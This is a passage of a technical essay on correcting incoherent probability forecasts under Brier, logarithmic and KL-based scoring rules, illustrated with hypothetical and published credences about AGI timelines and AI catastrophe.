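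Pettigrew also describes these two corrections geometrically, using a square with the credence in the claim along the bottom and the credence in its negation up the side. The coherent forecasts form the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The Brier correction moves the stated credences to this diagonal at a right angle. The generalized KL correction moves them along the ray from the bottom-left corner, so it preserves their ratio. The more cautious correction is the one whose higher credence is closer to one half. This is the Brier correction when the stated credences add up to less than 1, as Amira's and Benito's do, and the generalized KL correction when they add up to more than 1.

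The Brier and logarithmic scores each give Amira and the third expert the same correction. Both scores treat a credence of 0.1 in a negation like a credence of 0.9 in the claim, so both experts have in effect given the claim 0.5 and 0.9, in opposite orders. The correction averages these two numbers by the same rule that applied to D and T. Generalized KL doesn't treat a claim and its negation alike, and it gives the two experts quite different corrections.

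### Two corrections that share the name "KL"

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. The name can mean two different things when applied to a list of credences, so telling Amira to use "the KL correction" doesn't determine whether she should say 0.75 or 0.83.

One is the binary KL divergence, which is the divergence of the logarithmic score as defined here:

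p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)), summed over the propositions.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, interpret the logarithmic divergence as the extra surprise that a person with credences c should expect if the true probabilities are p. They credit Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari with proposing it as a way to correct incoherent probabilities. Minimizing it shifts the log-odds of Amira's credences and gives her a corrected credence of 0.75.

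The other is the generalized KL divergence,

p ln(p/c) − p + c, summed over the propositions,

which gives Amira 0.83. Pettigrew calls the logarithmic score the one "associated with" this divergence, while Hess and Levine derive the binary version from the logarithmic score. Both descriptions make sense, because people use the name "logarithmic score" for two rules as well. Neyman and Roughgarden's logarithmic rule applies to a whole probability distribution and depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The logarithmic score used for D and T also charges for confidence in propositions that turn out false.

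Generalized KL has its own scoring rule, which we can derive from its curve. The penalty for a credence x is x − 1 − ln x if the proposition is true and x if it is false. On a partition, the penalties add up to the total of the credences, minus 1, minus the logarithm of the credence in the true proposition. Coherent credences on a partition total 1, so only the logarithm term remains and the rule gives the same scores as Neyman and Roughgarden's. The rule also scores incoherent forecasts. It adds to the penalty any amount by which the total exceeds 1, and subtracts any amount by which it falls short.

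Hess and Levine explain why one might leave out the part of the binary formula that covers false propositions. On a partition, whenever one proposition is false another is true, so counting the surprise at both is arguably redundant. But p ln(p/c) can't measure distance by itself, since it is negative whenever p is below c. Moving from 0.2 to 0.1, for instance, would count as a distance of −0.07. The extra terms −p + c in generalized KL fix this. They sum to zero when the two forecasts have the same total, and Hess and Levine prove that p ln(p/c) then works without them. They also prove that the logarithmic score is the only differentiable proper score that allows this shortcut.

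The choice between the two divergences also affects D and T, although the corrections of 0.143 and 0.141 are almost the same. Suppose the forecaster had expressed the same opinions as a credence of 0.80 that AI will not cause a catastrophe by 2040 and 0.90 that AGI will not exist by then. The geometric mean of these credences is 0.849, so generalized KL would now give D and T a credence of 0.151 each. The rewording moves the generalized KL correction from below the Brier value of 0.150 to above it, but doesn't change the corrections under the Brier and logarithmic scores.

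### Which credence gives way

The differences between the scores follow a pattern, which is easiest to see when the clash is small. Write φ″(c) for the rate at which the slope changes at c, or how sharply the curve bends there. For a small move from c to p, the change in slope is about φ″(c) times the size of the move. On a partition the slope has to change by the same K everywhere, so

p − c ≈ K / φ″(c).

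Each credence therefore moves in proportion to 1/φ″(c). It moves least where the curve bends most sharply.

For the Brier score, 1/φ″ is always 1/2, so all credences move equally. For the logarithmic score, it is c(1 − c), which is 0.25 at one half but less than 0.01 at 0.01 or 0.99, so credences near 0 or 1 barely move. For generalized KL, it is c, which limits movement near 0 but not near 1. For the spherical score, it is (c² + (1 − c)²)^(3/2), which rises from 0.35 at one half to 1 at both ends, so extreme credences move most, the opposite of the logarithmic score.

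Another hypothetical forecaster assigns 0.60 to AGI without a catastrophe by 2040, 0.38 to no AGI and 0.05 to a catastrophe. These credences add up to 1.03, so a coherent correction must reduce their sum by 0.03.

| Score or divergence | AGI, no catastrophe (0.60) | No AGI (0.38) | Catastrophe (0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.040 |
| Logarithmic | 0.586 | 0.367 | 0.047 |
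| Generalized KL | 0.583 | 0.369 | 0.049 |
| Spherical | 0.593 | 0.373 | 0.034 |

Correcting an error of three percentage points in the total lowers this forecaster's p(doom) by a fifth under the Brier score, about a third under the spherical score, and about a twentieth under the logarithmic score.

The sharp bend near 0 and 1 also makes incoherence between extreme credences larger under the logarithmic score. Credences of 0.50 in a claim and 0.48 in its negation add up to 0.02 less than 1, as do credences of 0.97 and 0.01. Under the Brier score, both pairs have an incoherence of 0.0002. Under the logarithmic score, they have incoherences of about 0.0004 and 0.0055, respectively. Hess and Levine derive a general approximation for this case and note that it matches the intuition behind logarithmic scoring that the same absolute error matters more when the probabilities are extreme.

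The choice of score determines which kind of credence the correction changes most, regardless of how the forecaster arrived at it. The logarithmic score limits changes to a 5% credence in catastrophe equally, whether that credence came from years of study or a passing mood. For a given score, the correction depends only on the credences' numerical values unless the forecaster adds weights to reflect how well supported each one is.

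When D and T clash, D always has the higher credence. If the two credences average less than one half, T has the more extreme credence, and the logarithmic correction lands closer to T than to D. In the original example, D falls by 0.057 and T rises by 0.043. Switching from Brier to logarithmic correction therefore lowers p(doom) when the clashing credences average less than one half, raises it when they average more, and leaves it unchanged when they average exactly one half.

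### When the gap is large

When the credences in D and T are close together, the curve bends about equally at both, so every score gives a correction near the midpoint. For 0.16 and 0.14, the Brier correction is 0.1500 and the logarithmic correction is 0.1497. The difference between the two corrections grows roughly with the square of the gap between the credences. Going back to 0.20 and 0.10 makes the gap five times as large and the difference about 25 times as large, but still only 0.007.

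Brier and logarithmic scoring give very different corrections when one credence is moderate and the other is very small. Suppose a forecaster gives D a credence of 0.10 but gives AGI by 2040 only 0.001. The Brier score corrects both credences to 0.0505, which cuts the forecaster's p(doom) roughly in half. The logarithmic score corrects both to 0.0104, which cuts p(doom) by about 90%, and generalized KL gives nearly the same value, 0.0100.

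Both corrections divide the change evenly between D and T, but the Brier correction does so in probability and the logarithmic correction in log odds. The Brier correction lowers D by 0.0495 and raises T by 0.0495, which multiplies the forecaster's credence in AGI by about 50. The logarithmic correction divides the odds on D by about 10.5 and multiplies the odds on T by the same factor. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that someone who uses the logarithmic rule is judging 0.01 and 0.001 to be quite different, while someone who uses the quadratic (Brier) rule is judging them to be very similar. Measured by the change in φ′, the step from 0.001 to 0.01 is nearly three times as large as the step from 0.10 to 0.20 under the logarithmic score, but less than a tenth as large under the Brier score.

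The effect also occurs near certainty, where the two KL divergences give different corrections. If a forecaster assigns 0.999 to D and 0.90 to T, the logarithmic correction is 0.990, again close to the extreme credence. Generalized KL gives 0.948, slightly below the Brier value of 0.950.

One of Hess and Levine's examples shows the same thing on a partition, with stated credences of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99, which sum to 1.69. The logarithmic correction is 0.01, 0.11 and 0.89, so the near-certain credence keeps most of its value and the other two lose most of theirs. The generalized KL correction divides each credence by 1.69, giving 0.06, 0.36 and 0.59. The Brier correction is 0, 0.305 and 0.695, which rules out the first proposition.

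### How the Brier correction can erase a small risk

The Brier correction produces a zero when the amount it would subtract from each credence is larger than one of them. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.90 to AGI without a catastrophe by 2040, 0.50 to no AGI and 0.05 to a catastrophe. These credences add up to 1.45, so the Brier correction would normally subtract 0.15 from each. That would leave catastrophe at −0.10, which isn't a possible credence. The nearest coherent forecast instead has catastrophe at 0 and the other two credences lowered by 0.20 each, which removes the remaining excess of 0.40.

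| Score or divergence | AGI, no catastrophe (0.90) | No AGI (0.50) | Catastrophe (0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | 0.742 | 0.242 | 0.017 |
| Generalized KL | 0.621 | 0.345 | 0.034 |

The Brier correction lowers this forecaster's credence in catastrophe from 0.05 to 0. The forecaster's mistake may have had nothing to do with catastrophe, since the other two credences alone add up to 1.40. With those two held at 0.90 and 0.50, the Brier correction would set any credence in catastrophe of 0.20 or less to 0.

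The dominance theorem still holds, so the correction lowers the Brier penalty even if the catastrophe happens, from 1.9625 to 1.58. Moving the credence in catastrophe from 0.05 to 0 raises the penalty slightly, but lowering the credences in the two false propositions reduces it by much more. In each of the other two cases, the penalty falls by 0.0825.

The Brier correction can also reduce a small credence to zero when the incoherence is much milder. Suppose the credences are 0.60, 0.42 and 0.005, the last being the credence in catastrophe. They total only 1.025, but an equal share of the excess is about 0.008, which is more than the credence in catastrophe. The Brier correction is therefore 0.59, 0.41 and 0. The logarithmic correction lowers the credence in catastrophe only slightly, to 0.0048.

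Corrections under the logarithmic score and generalized KL never reduce a positive credence to zero, because the first multiplies the odds by a positive factor and the second multiplies the credences by a positive factor. More generally, a correction can reduce a positive credence to zero only if the slope φ′ is finite at 0, which happens when the score gives a finite penalty for assigning credence 0 to something that turns out true. The spherical score's penalty for that mistake is 1, and its correction also reduces the credence in catastrophe to zero, changing 0.90, 0.50 and 0.05 to 0.664, 0.336 and 0.

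## When one of the clashing numbers is a conditional probability

AI risk forecasts often come in three parts: the chance of AGI by some date, the chance of a catastrophe if AGI arrives, and the overall chance of a catastrophe. The second number is a conditional probability, written P(D given T), which is the probability of D on the assumption that T is true. Since D entails T, the three numbers must obey the product rule:

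P(D) = P(T) × P(D given T).

Suppose a new forecaster assigns credence 0.5 to AGI by 2040, 0.4 to catastrophe given AGI, and 0.10 to catastrophe. The first two numbers imply 0.20 for catastrophe, twice the forecaster's 0.10. Any two of the three numbers are compatible, so the clash appears only when all three are considered together.

### A curved set of coherent forecasts

The coherent pairs of credences in D and T filled a flat triangle, but the coherent triples form a saddle-shaped surface inside a cube, because the third number must equal the product of the first two. *Incoherence correction strategies in statistical matching* (Capotorti and Vantaggi, 2011) uses a surface with the same equation to show that the set of coherent credences need not be convex. For example, (0.2, 0.8, 0.16) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.16) are both coherent, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.16), is not, because the product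 of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.25.

The earlier proof that the nearest coherent forecast dominates an incoherent one does not apply here, because it requires the set of coherent forecasts to be convex. Also, if AGI never arrives, a credence in catastrophe given AGI has no truth value to measure it against.

### Scoring a conditional credence

De Finetti dealt with the second problem by calling off a conditional bet when its condition is false. If someone bets on catastrophe given AGI and AGI doesn't arrive, nobody wins or loses. *Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2011) treats penalties the same way. A conditional credence x gets the usual penalty s(1, x) if T and D are both true, s(0, x) if T is true and D is false, and no penalty if T is false.

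Penalizing x only when AGI arrives keeps the incentive to be honest. The expected penalty for stating x is P(T) times the ordinary expected penalty, so as long as P(T) is above zero, it is still lowest when x is the forecaster's actual conditional credence. If the rule also penalized x when AGI did not arrive, the forecaster would do best to state P(D) instead.

Write t, r and d for the credences in T, in D given T, and in D. The total Brier penalty is then:

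- t² + d² if there is no AGI;
- (1 − t)² + r² + d² if AGI arrives without a catastrophe;
- (1 − t)² + (1 − r)² + (1 − d)² if AGI causes a catastrophe.

For the stated credences, the three totals are 0.26, 0.42 and 1.42.

Gilio and Sanfilippo prove that the link between coherence and dominance still holds for conditional credences. Under any bounded, continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, a set of conditional credences is coherent exactly when no other set scores at least as well in every case. In the proof, they replace the missing truth value with the forecaster's own credence. The three cases become the points (0, 0.4, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), where 0.4 is the forecaster's credence in catastrophe given AGI. The weighted averages of these points form a triangle, and the forecaster's triple lies outside it.

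Because the triangle is convex, the projection argument still applies. Under the Brier score, the nearest point of the triangle is about (0.481, 0.354, 0.146), with penalties of 0.253, 0.415 and 1.415, so it dominates the stated triple. But it isn't coherent, since 0.481 × 0.354 is about 0.170, not 0.146. The triangle is only correct for a forecaster whose conditional probability is 0.4, and the projection changes that to 0.354. Gilio and Sanfilippo show that this change can't undo the improvement, which is enough to prove their theorem that something dominates the incoherent triple. However, the projection used in the proof may not be coherent.

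Gilio and Sanfilippo also define coherence more strictly than Schervish and colleagues did, which matters when the condition has probability zero. Someone who is certain that AGI won't arrive could give 0.9 to catastrophe given AGI and 0.7 to no catastrophe given AGI without violating the product rule, since both sides of it are zero. Under the stricter definition, these credences are incoherent. Schervish and colleagues had left open whether the equivalence would hold under such a restriction, and Gilio and Sanfilippo show that it does for the rules they consider. Biazzo, Gilio and Sanfilippo, in *Coherent conditional previsions and proper scoring rules*, extend the result from probabilities to expected values, such as the expected number of deaths given AGI.

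### Weighting by the probability of the condition

To find a coherent correction, one can search over probability distributions instead of triples. A distribution for this example gives a probability to each of the three cases (no AGI, harmless AGI, catastrophic AGI), and the distributions form a flat triangle even though the triples they produce don't. Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2009), in *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments*, compare the stated credences with a distribution in this way. For each stated credence they take the logarithmic score's divergence (binary KL) and multiply it by the probability that the distribution gives to the condition. In the example, the total is

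Δ = K(t, 0.5) + t · K(r, 0.4) + K(d, 0.10), with d = t · r,

where K(p, c) is the binary KL divergence for a candidate credence p and a stated credence c. Ordinary credences have no condition, so their weight is 1.

Δ is the expected extra penalty the stated credences would get, compared with the distribution's own credences, if the distribution were right. The penalty on r applies only if AGI arrives, which happens with probability t, so the term for r is weighted by t.

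Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2010), in *Correction of incoherent conditional probability assessments*, work out the formal properties of Δ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distribution reproduces the stated credences exactly. It is convex in the distribution and always has a minimum. If some minimizing distribution gives every condition a positive probability, there is exactly one nearest coherent set of credences. If minimizing Δ gives some condition a probability of zero, the minimizing distributions still agree on every conditional credence whose condition has a positive probability. The remaining credences need another round of correction, restricted to the conditions that got zero. Δ isn't defined for stated credences of exactly 0 or 1.

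Three numbers are easy to correct, but the task gets hard for long lists because even checking whether a list of conditional credences is coherent is NP-complete, as Capotorti and colleagues point out. In *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic data sets*, Baioletti and Capotorti (2023) propose a mixed integer programming method that at least keeps memory use manageable.

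### Working the example

For the Brier version, replace each K with a squared difference:

(t − 0.5)² + t(r − 0.4)² + (tr − 0.10)².

At the minimum, a small change in r or in t makes no difference. For r, after dividing by 2t, this gives

(r − 0.4) + (tr − 0.10) = 0, so r = 0.5/(1 + t).

For t, it gives

2(t − 0.5) + (r − 0.4)² + 2r(tr − 0.10) = 0.

Solving the two equations numerically gives t = 0.4773, r = 0.3385 and d = 0.1615. The equation for r makes the conditional credence fall by exactly as much as the credence in catastrophe rises, which is 0.0615 here.

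For the logarithmic version, the two conditions simplify to

r/(1 − r) × d/(1 − d) = (0.4/0.6) × (0.10/0.90)

and

t/(1 − t) = 0.6/(1 − r).

Together with d = tr, these give the exact solution t = 13/28, r = 4/13 and d = 1/7, or about 0.464, 0.308 and 0.143. The forecaster's p(doom) therefore rises from 10% to about 16% under the Brier score and about 14% under the logarithmic score.

| Score and credences | No AGI | AGI, no catastrophe | AGI and catastrophe |
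| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier, stated | 0.2600 | 0.4200 | 1.4200 |
| Brier, corrected | 0.2539 | 0.4139 | 1.4139 |
| Logarithmic, stated | 0.7985 | 1.3093 | 3.9120 |
| Logarithmic, corrected | 0.7783 | 1.2891 | 3.8918 |

Both corrections dominate the stated credences. The Brier correction lowers the penalty by 0.0061 in each of the three cases, and the logarithmic correction lowers it by 0.0202 in each. The reductions are equal across cases because each correction comes from the distribution that minimizes the weighted divergence. Moving a little probability from one case to another changes the corrected credences slightly, but under a strictly proper score, a slight change from the best credences has almost no effect on their expected penalty. The divergence therefore changes at a rate equal to the reduction in the case that gains probability minus the reduction in the case that loses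 it. If those reductions differed, moving some probability between the cases would lower the divergence, and the distribution wouldn't be at the minimum.

So the saving is the same in every case with positive probability, and at least as large in any case with zero probability. The average saving equals the minimum divergence, so that is also the guaranteed saving. No other forecast can guarantee more, by the same averaging argument as for ordinary credences. This reasoning also covers the logarithmic score, which Gilio and Sanfilippo's theorem excludes because its penalties are unbounded.

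The weight t is essential because straight-line distance counts a change in the conditional credence in full, even though the forecaster is scored on that credence only if AGI arrives. The point on the curved surface nearest to the stated triple in straight-line distance is about (0.473, 0.365, 0.173). If AGI arrives without a catastrophe, this point's Brier penalty is 0.441, worse than 0.420 for the stated credences.

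### The same opinions in another form

Suppose the forecaster never states the conditional credence. They multiply 0.5 by 0.4 and report 0.20 for catastrophe, then report 0.10 when someone asks again in different words. The forecaster now has two credences in the same proposition, and the Brier correction sets both to their average, 0.15. The credence in AGI stays at 0.5, because 0.15 doesn't conflict with it.

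| Form of the forecast | P(T), Brier | P(D), Brier | P(T), logarithmic | P(D), logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(T), P(D given T) and P(D) | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.464 | 0.143 |
| P(T) and two credences in D | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.143 |

Under the Brier score, rewording changes the corrected p(doom) by more than one percentage point. Under the logarithmic score, rewording changes only the timeline, and the corrected p(doom) is 1/7 in both forms.

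The logarithmic score behaves this way because logarithms turn products into sums. The total penalty on the credences of 0.5 in AGI and 0.4 in catastrophe given AGI is −log 0.5 if there is no AGI, −log 0.3 if AGI is harmless, and −log 0.2 if it is catastrophic. The numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are the probabilities that the two credences imply for these three cases. The correction therefore combines the implied credence of 0.20 in catastrophe with the stated 0.10 as it would any two credences in one proposition. The other two cases keep their ratio of 5 to 3 and share the probability that catastrophe loses, so "no AGI" becomes more probable and P(T) falls.

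The correction can lower the credence in a condition even when no other credence conflicts with it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI 0.5, catastrophe given AGI 0.4, and no catastrophe given AGI also 0.4. Only the last two numbers are incoherent, since they should add up to 1, and both scores correct them to 0.5 each. But both scores also lower the credence in AGI to 0.49. Correcting only the conditional credences would reduce the forecaster's penalty if AGI arrived but not if it didn't, because those credences are scored only if AGI arrives. Slightly lowering the credence in AGI spreads the reduction across both cases.

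Capotorti and Vantaggi regard this as a drawback when merging data from different surveys. In one of their examples, a contradiction elsewhere changes the probability of a consistent background variable from 0.333 to 0.373. They propose fixing the weights at the stated probabilities of the conditions, so that the correction changes only the credences under the condition where the contradiction occurs.

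Several corrections have been tried on data about Italian employees. In one file, 6 of the 9 people over 65 were managers. In another, 10 of the 15 people over 65 had no more than compulsory schooling. The two groups can't overlap, because a manager needs more schooling than that, yet each seems to contain two thirds of the people over 65. The corrected share of managers in this age group is 0.533 under squared distance, 0.499 under the discrepancy with fixed weights and 0.486 under generalized KL.

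### A published forecast that may not cohere

The best source of linked AI forecasts is a set of reviews of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report splits the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps:

- Advanced AI systems that can plan and act strategically become feasible.
- There are strong incentives to build them.
- Aligning them is much harder than building misaligned systems that still look attractive to deploy.
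- Some of them seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
- This escalates until humanity is permanently disempowered.
- The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Each of the six probabilities is conditional on all the earlier steps happening, so their product is the probability that all six steps happen.

In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives the six steps probabilities of 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. These multiply to about 44%, but his overall figure for catastrophe is 65%. He says his real distribution is somewhat more pessimistic than the product, for reasons relating to the "multiple-stage fallacy", the idea that splitting an event into many steps biases the answer downwards. This may happen because people don't fully take the earlier steps for granted when they judge the later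 ones, or because they avoid extreme probabilities.

Despite the gap, Kokotajlo's numbers are coherent if his 65% includes about 21 percentage points for catastrophes that come about without all six steps. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland gives 30% for catastrophe through the six steps, which matches the product of his probabilities for the steps, and a separate 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. Nate Soares's probabilities in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* multiply to 77%. He finds this a bit low, partly because of the multi-stage fallacy and partly because catastrophe could come from outside the premises. He doesn't say how much each contributes, so there is no definite number to correct.

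Kokotajlo's remark refers to the steps, so his 65% is plausibly his credence that all six will happen. If so, the logarithmic correction takes the geometric mean of the odds for 44% and 65%, which gives about 54%. It raises the probability of every step, including the first from 77% to 81% and the third from 75% to 81%.

The Brier correction is about 59%. It raises the last two steps from Kokotajlo's 95% and 98% to 100%, which removes the small chance that things go wrong at first but humanity avoids disempowerment. Kokotajlo apparently trusts his direct estimate of 65% more than the product, and would presumably prefer to keep it and raise the steps further. Both corrections are calculated without using that preference.

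### Survey medians

Published AI forecasts are often medians from a group, and these can break the product rule even when every respondent obeys it. Three hypothetical respondents are enough to reproduce the triple from the worked example:

| Respondent | P(T) | P(D given T) | P(D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

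Each respondent is coherent, but two of the medians come from the first respondent and the other comes from the second. The averages are incoherent too, since the average credence in catastrophe is 0.30, while the averages for the other two columns multiply to about 0.25. Averaging coherent forecasts always gives a coherent one when the credences are all unconditional, but not always when one is conditional, because the coherent forecasts then lie on a curved surface.

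The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's six steps. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) reports medians of 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. The median direct estimate of the overall probability is 1%, about five times as high. The survey included a question about whether the forecasters' own products differed from their direct estimates, so some of them may well have been incoherent, but we can't tell from the medians.

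Other pairs of medians in the same project look inconsistent but use different definitions. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 but an 80% chance that the systems described in the report would be feasible by then. Carlsmith notes that the two are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, although he doubts whether the difference justifies so large a gap. Anyone looking for incoherence in a survey has to check each respondent's answers separately and make sure that the questions use the same definitions and dates.

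## Other choices on which the nearest correction depends

The forecaster who gives 0.20 to D (catastrophe) and 0.10 to T (AGI) moves both credences to 0.15 under the Brier score. This calculation assumes that the two credences have equal weight, that D and T are the only propositions considered, and that the divergence is measured from the corrected credences to the stated ones. Changing the weights or the set of propositions can change the correction more than switching from the Brier score to the logarithmic score. Some measures of incoherence also use distances that don't come from a proper score.

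### Weights

An additive score can count some propositions more than others, as Babic notes in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*. If the weights are fixed in advance, the score stays strictly proper, because multiplying the penalty on D by a positive constant doesn't change which credence has the lowest expected penalty. The dominance theorem therefore covers weighted scores too.

Give D a weight of w and T a weight of 1 − w. The Brier divergence of the pair (x, x) from the stated credences becomes

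w(x − 0.20)² + (1 − w)(x − 0.10)²,

which is smallest at x = 0.10 + 0.10w. Every number strictly between 0.10 and 0.20 is therefore the nearest correction under some weighting. The same is true of the logarithmic score, which takes a weighted average of the log-odds.

| Weight on D | Brier | Logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.143 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.187 |

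With equal weights, the logarithmic correction is 1/7. The Brier score gives the same correction when the weight on D is 3/7. In this example, switching from the Brier score to the logarithmic score has the same effect as lowering the weight on D from 0.50 to about 0.43.

Each correction guarantees an improvement only under the weights used to compute it. With a weight of 0.9 on D, moving both credences to 0.19 lowers the weighted Brier penalty in every case. But if AGI doesn't arrive, the same change raises the unweighted penalty from 0.050 to 0.072. Under the unweighted Brier score, a shared credence dominates the stated ones only if it lies between about 0.149 and 0.158.

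There are at least two reasons to weight D more heavily, and they can conflict. Accuracy about a catastrophe matters more than accuracy about a date, and the forecaster may have thought harder about D than about T. But a forecaster could easily care most about the question they know least about, and weighting by importance would then protect their least reliable credence from correction.

Equal weights aren't neutral either. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. With equal weights, the Brier correction is 0.5 for each. With a weight of w on heads and 1 − w on tails, the corrected credence in heads is 0.8 − 0.6w, which approaches the known chance of 0.2 only as w approaches 1. Konek points out that the philosopher Julia Staffel recommends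 moving to the closest coherent credences only when nothing suggests that one credence deserves more revision than another. Joshua's knowledge of the coin suggests that his credence in tails deserves more revision.

Weights affect the nearest correction to an incoherent forecast, but not which forecasts are incoherent. De Finetti's test based on the Brier score already allowed any positive weights, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) explain in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*. They prove that the same forecasts fail the test when each credence has its own strictly proper score, for a large class of scores that excludes the logarithmic one. The projection argument also works when some of the scores are logarithmic, as long as no stated credence is 0 or 1.

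Scoring different credences by different rules can greatly change the correction. If one forecasting platform grades D by the Brier score and another grades T by the logarithmic score, the nearest correction under the sum of the two penalties is 0.116. If the platforms swap rules, it is 0.177. The logarithmic curve bends much more sharply than the Brier curve at these credences, so the credence graded by the logarithmic score moves less. Rescaling one of the scores would also change the correction, because it is equivalent to changing that score's weight.

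All of this requires the weights to stay the same however the facts turn out. It is tempting to say that errors about catastrophe should count double if the catastrophe happens. But a forecaster whose credence in D is 0.20 would then expect a penalty of

2 × 0.20(1 − x)² + 0.80x²

for stating x, which is lowest at x = 1/3. The score is no longer proper, because it rewards the forecaster for exaggerating. *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory* (2019) presses this as a general problem for attempts to derive rules of rational belief from accuracy. How much a proposition matters often does depend on how things turn out, and the paper argues that there is no good way to build this into the theory while keeping the scores proper.

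A proper score can still treat the two kinds of error differently. The score behind generalized KL gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0 to something true, but a penalty of only 1 for assigning 1 to something false. However, multiplying a proper score's penalty by a factor that depends on the outcome makes the score improper.

### The list of propositions

Suppose the forecaster also states a credence of 0.80 that AI will not cause a catastrophe by 2040. This matches the 0.20 for D and adds no new opinion, but it adds a third penalty. If D and T both move to x, then not-D must move to 1 − x, and its Brier divergence is (1 − x − 0.80)², which equals (x − 0.20)². The total penalty therefore includes D's term twice, which has the same effect as giving D a weight of 2/3.

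| Credences on the list | Brier correction of D | Logarithmic correction of D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D 0.20, T 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.143 |
| The same, plus not-D 0.80 | 0.167 | 0.160 |
| The same, plus not-T 0.90 | 0.133 | 0.127 |
| All four | 0.150 | 0.143 |

Adding not-D to the list raises both corrections by about 0.017, more than twice the 0.007 gap between the corrections the two scores give. Adding not-T instead lowers them by about as much. Adding both negations restores the original corrections, because each opinion again counts equally.

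Requiring every list to include all the negations wouldn't settle which other propositions belong on it. Suppose the forecaster is also asked for a credence in AGI arriving without a catastrophe, and answers 0.20. The credence in T should equal the credence in D plus this new credence, so the three stated credences are more incoherent than the original two. The Brier correction now assigns 0.10 to D, 0.20 to T and 0.10 to AGI without a catastrophe.

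The logarithmic score gives exactly the same correction, as does every other additive strictly proper score with a smooth curve, provided that it treats the three propositions alike. Each credence moves either from 0.10 to 0.20 or from 0.20 to 0.10, so each slope changes by the same amount, up or down, and the changes balance whatever the shape of the curve. The choice of score therefore makes no difference here, but adding one question lowered the Brier-corrected p(doom) from 15% to 10%.

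The answer to an additional question is a new opinion and ought to count for something, but this makes the correction depend on which questions someone happened to ask. Including every proposition that can be built out of D and T would remove this dependence, but it would require credences that the forecaster may never have formed. It would also set the opinions' relative weights by counting propositions, which seems arbitrary.

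Pettigrew finds a related problem in combining the forecasts of experts who are already coherent. Carmen and Donal each divide their credence among the next flu pandemic occurring in 2019, in 2020, or in neither year. Carmen's credences are 20%, 30% and 50%, and Donal's are 60%, 30% and 10%. The arithmetic averages give a 70% chance of a pandemic in one of the two years. Adding "2019 or 2020" as a fourth proposition does not change that figure.

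With generalized KL, the correction depends on which propositions are on the list. If the list contains only the three basic possibilities, taking the geometric mean of the two experts' credences in each and dividing by the total of those means gives 74.3% for "2019 or 2020". If "2019 or 2020" is added to the list, the coherent forecast with the smallest average divergence from the two experts gives it 72.8%. Pettigrew counts this as a reason to prefer squared distance, which presents no such choice.

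But this advantage depends on the experts being coherent. The average of their credences is then coherent on any list and needs no correction. If any expert's credences are incoherent, the Brier correction depends on the list too, as the change from 0.150 to 0.167 shows.

### The direction of the divergence

The corrections so far minimize D(p, c), where p is the coherent candidate and c is the stated credences. This is the extra penalty expected from stating c rather than p, calculated with the candidate's probabilities. Another way to find a nearby coherent forecast is to minimize D(c, p), the extra penalty expected from stating p rather than c, calculated with the stated credences for each proposition separately. This selects the coherent forecast that adds the least expected penalty according to the forecaster's current credences.

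For the Brier score, the direction makes no difference. Pettigrew notes that squared distance is the only symmetric Bregman divergence (up to a constant factor). Generalized KL isn't symmetric, but on a partition both directions amount to dividing each credence by the total. The logarithmic correction does change. To see how, take the reversed divergence for a single credence c and a candidate x, which is φ(c) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(c − x). As x increases, it changes at the rate

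φ″(x)(x − c).

Adding the rates for 0.20 and 0.10 gives φ″(x)(2x − 0.30), which is zero at x = 0.15 for every curve φ. The reversed logarithmic correction is therefore 0.15, the same as the Brier correction. Pettigrew proves more generally that reversed aggregation of several credences in the same proposition gives their arithmetic mean for every additive Bregman divergence.

This reversal doesn't make the scores agree for longer lists. For the earlier forecaster with credences of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.05, the reversed logarithmic correction is about 0.682, 0.292 and 0.025. The Brier correction is 0.700, 0.300 and 0, and the usual logarithmic one is 0.742, 0.242 and 0.017.

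Pettigrew argues for the usual direction on the grounds that only the forecast minimizing D(p, c) is guaranteed to be more accurate than the original. Under the spherical score, the reversed correction for D and T is 0.15, as it is under the other scores. If AGI causes a catastrophe, this correction has a spherical penalty of 1.652, slightly worse than the 1.647 for the stated credences. The projection in the usual direction, 0.153, does better than the stated credences in all three cases.

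Under the logarithmic score, the reversed correction of 0.15 also happens to dominate the stated credences, but it guarantees an improvement of only 0.0035, compared with 0.020 for the usual correction of 1/7. This is a good reason to use the usual direction when the aim is a guaranteed gain in accuracy.

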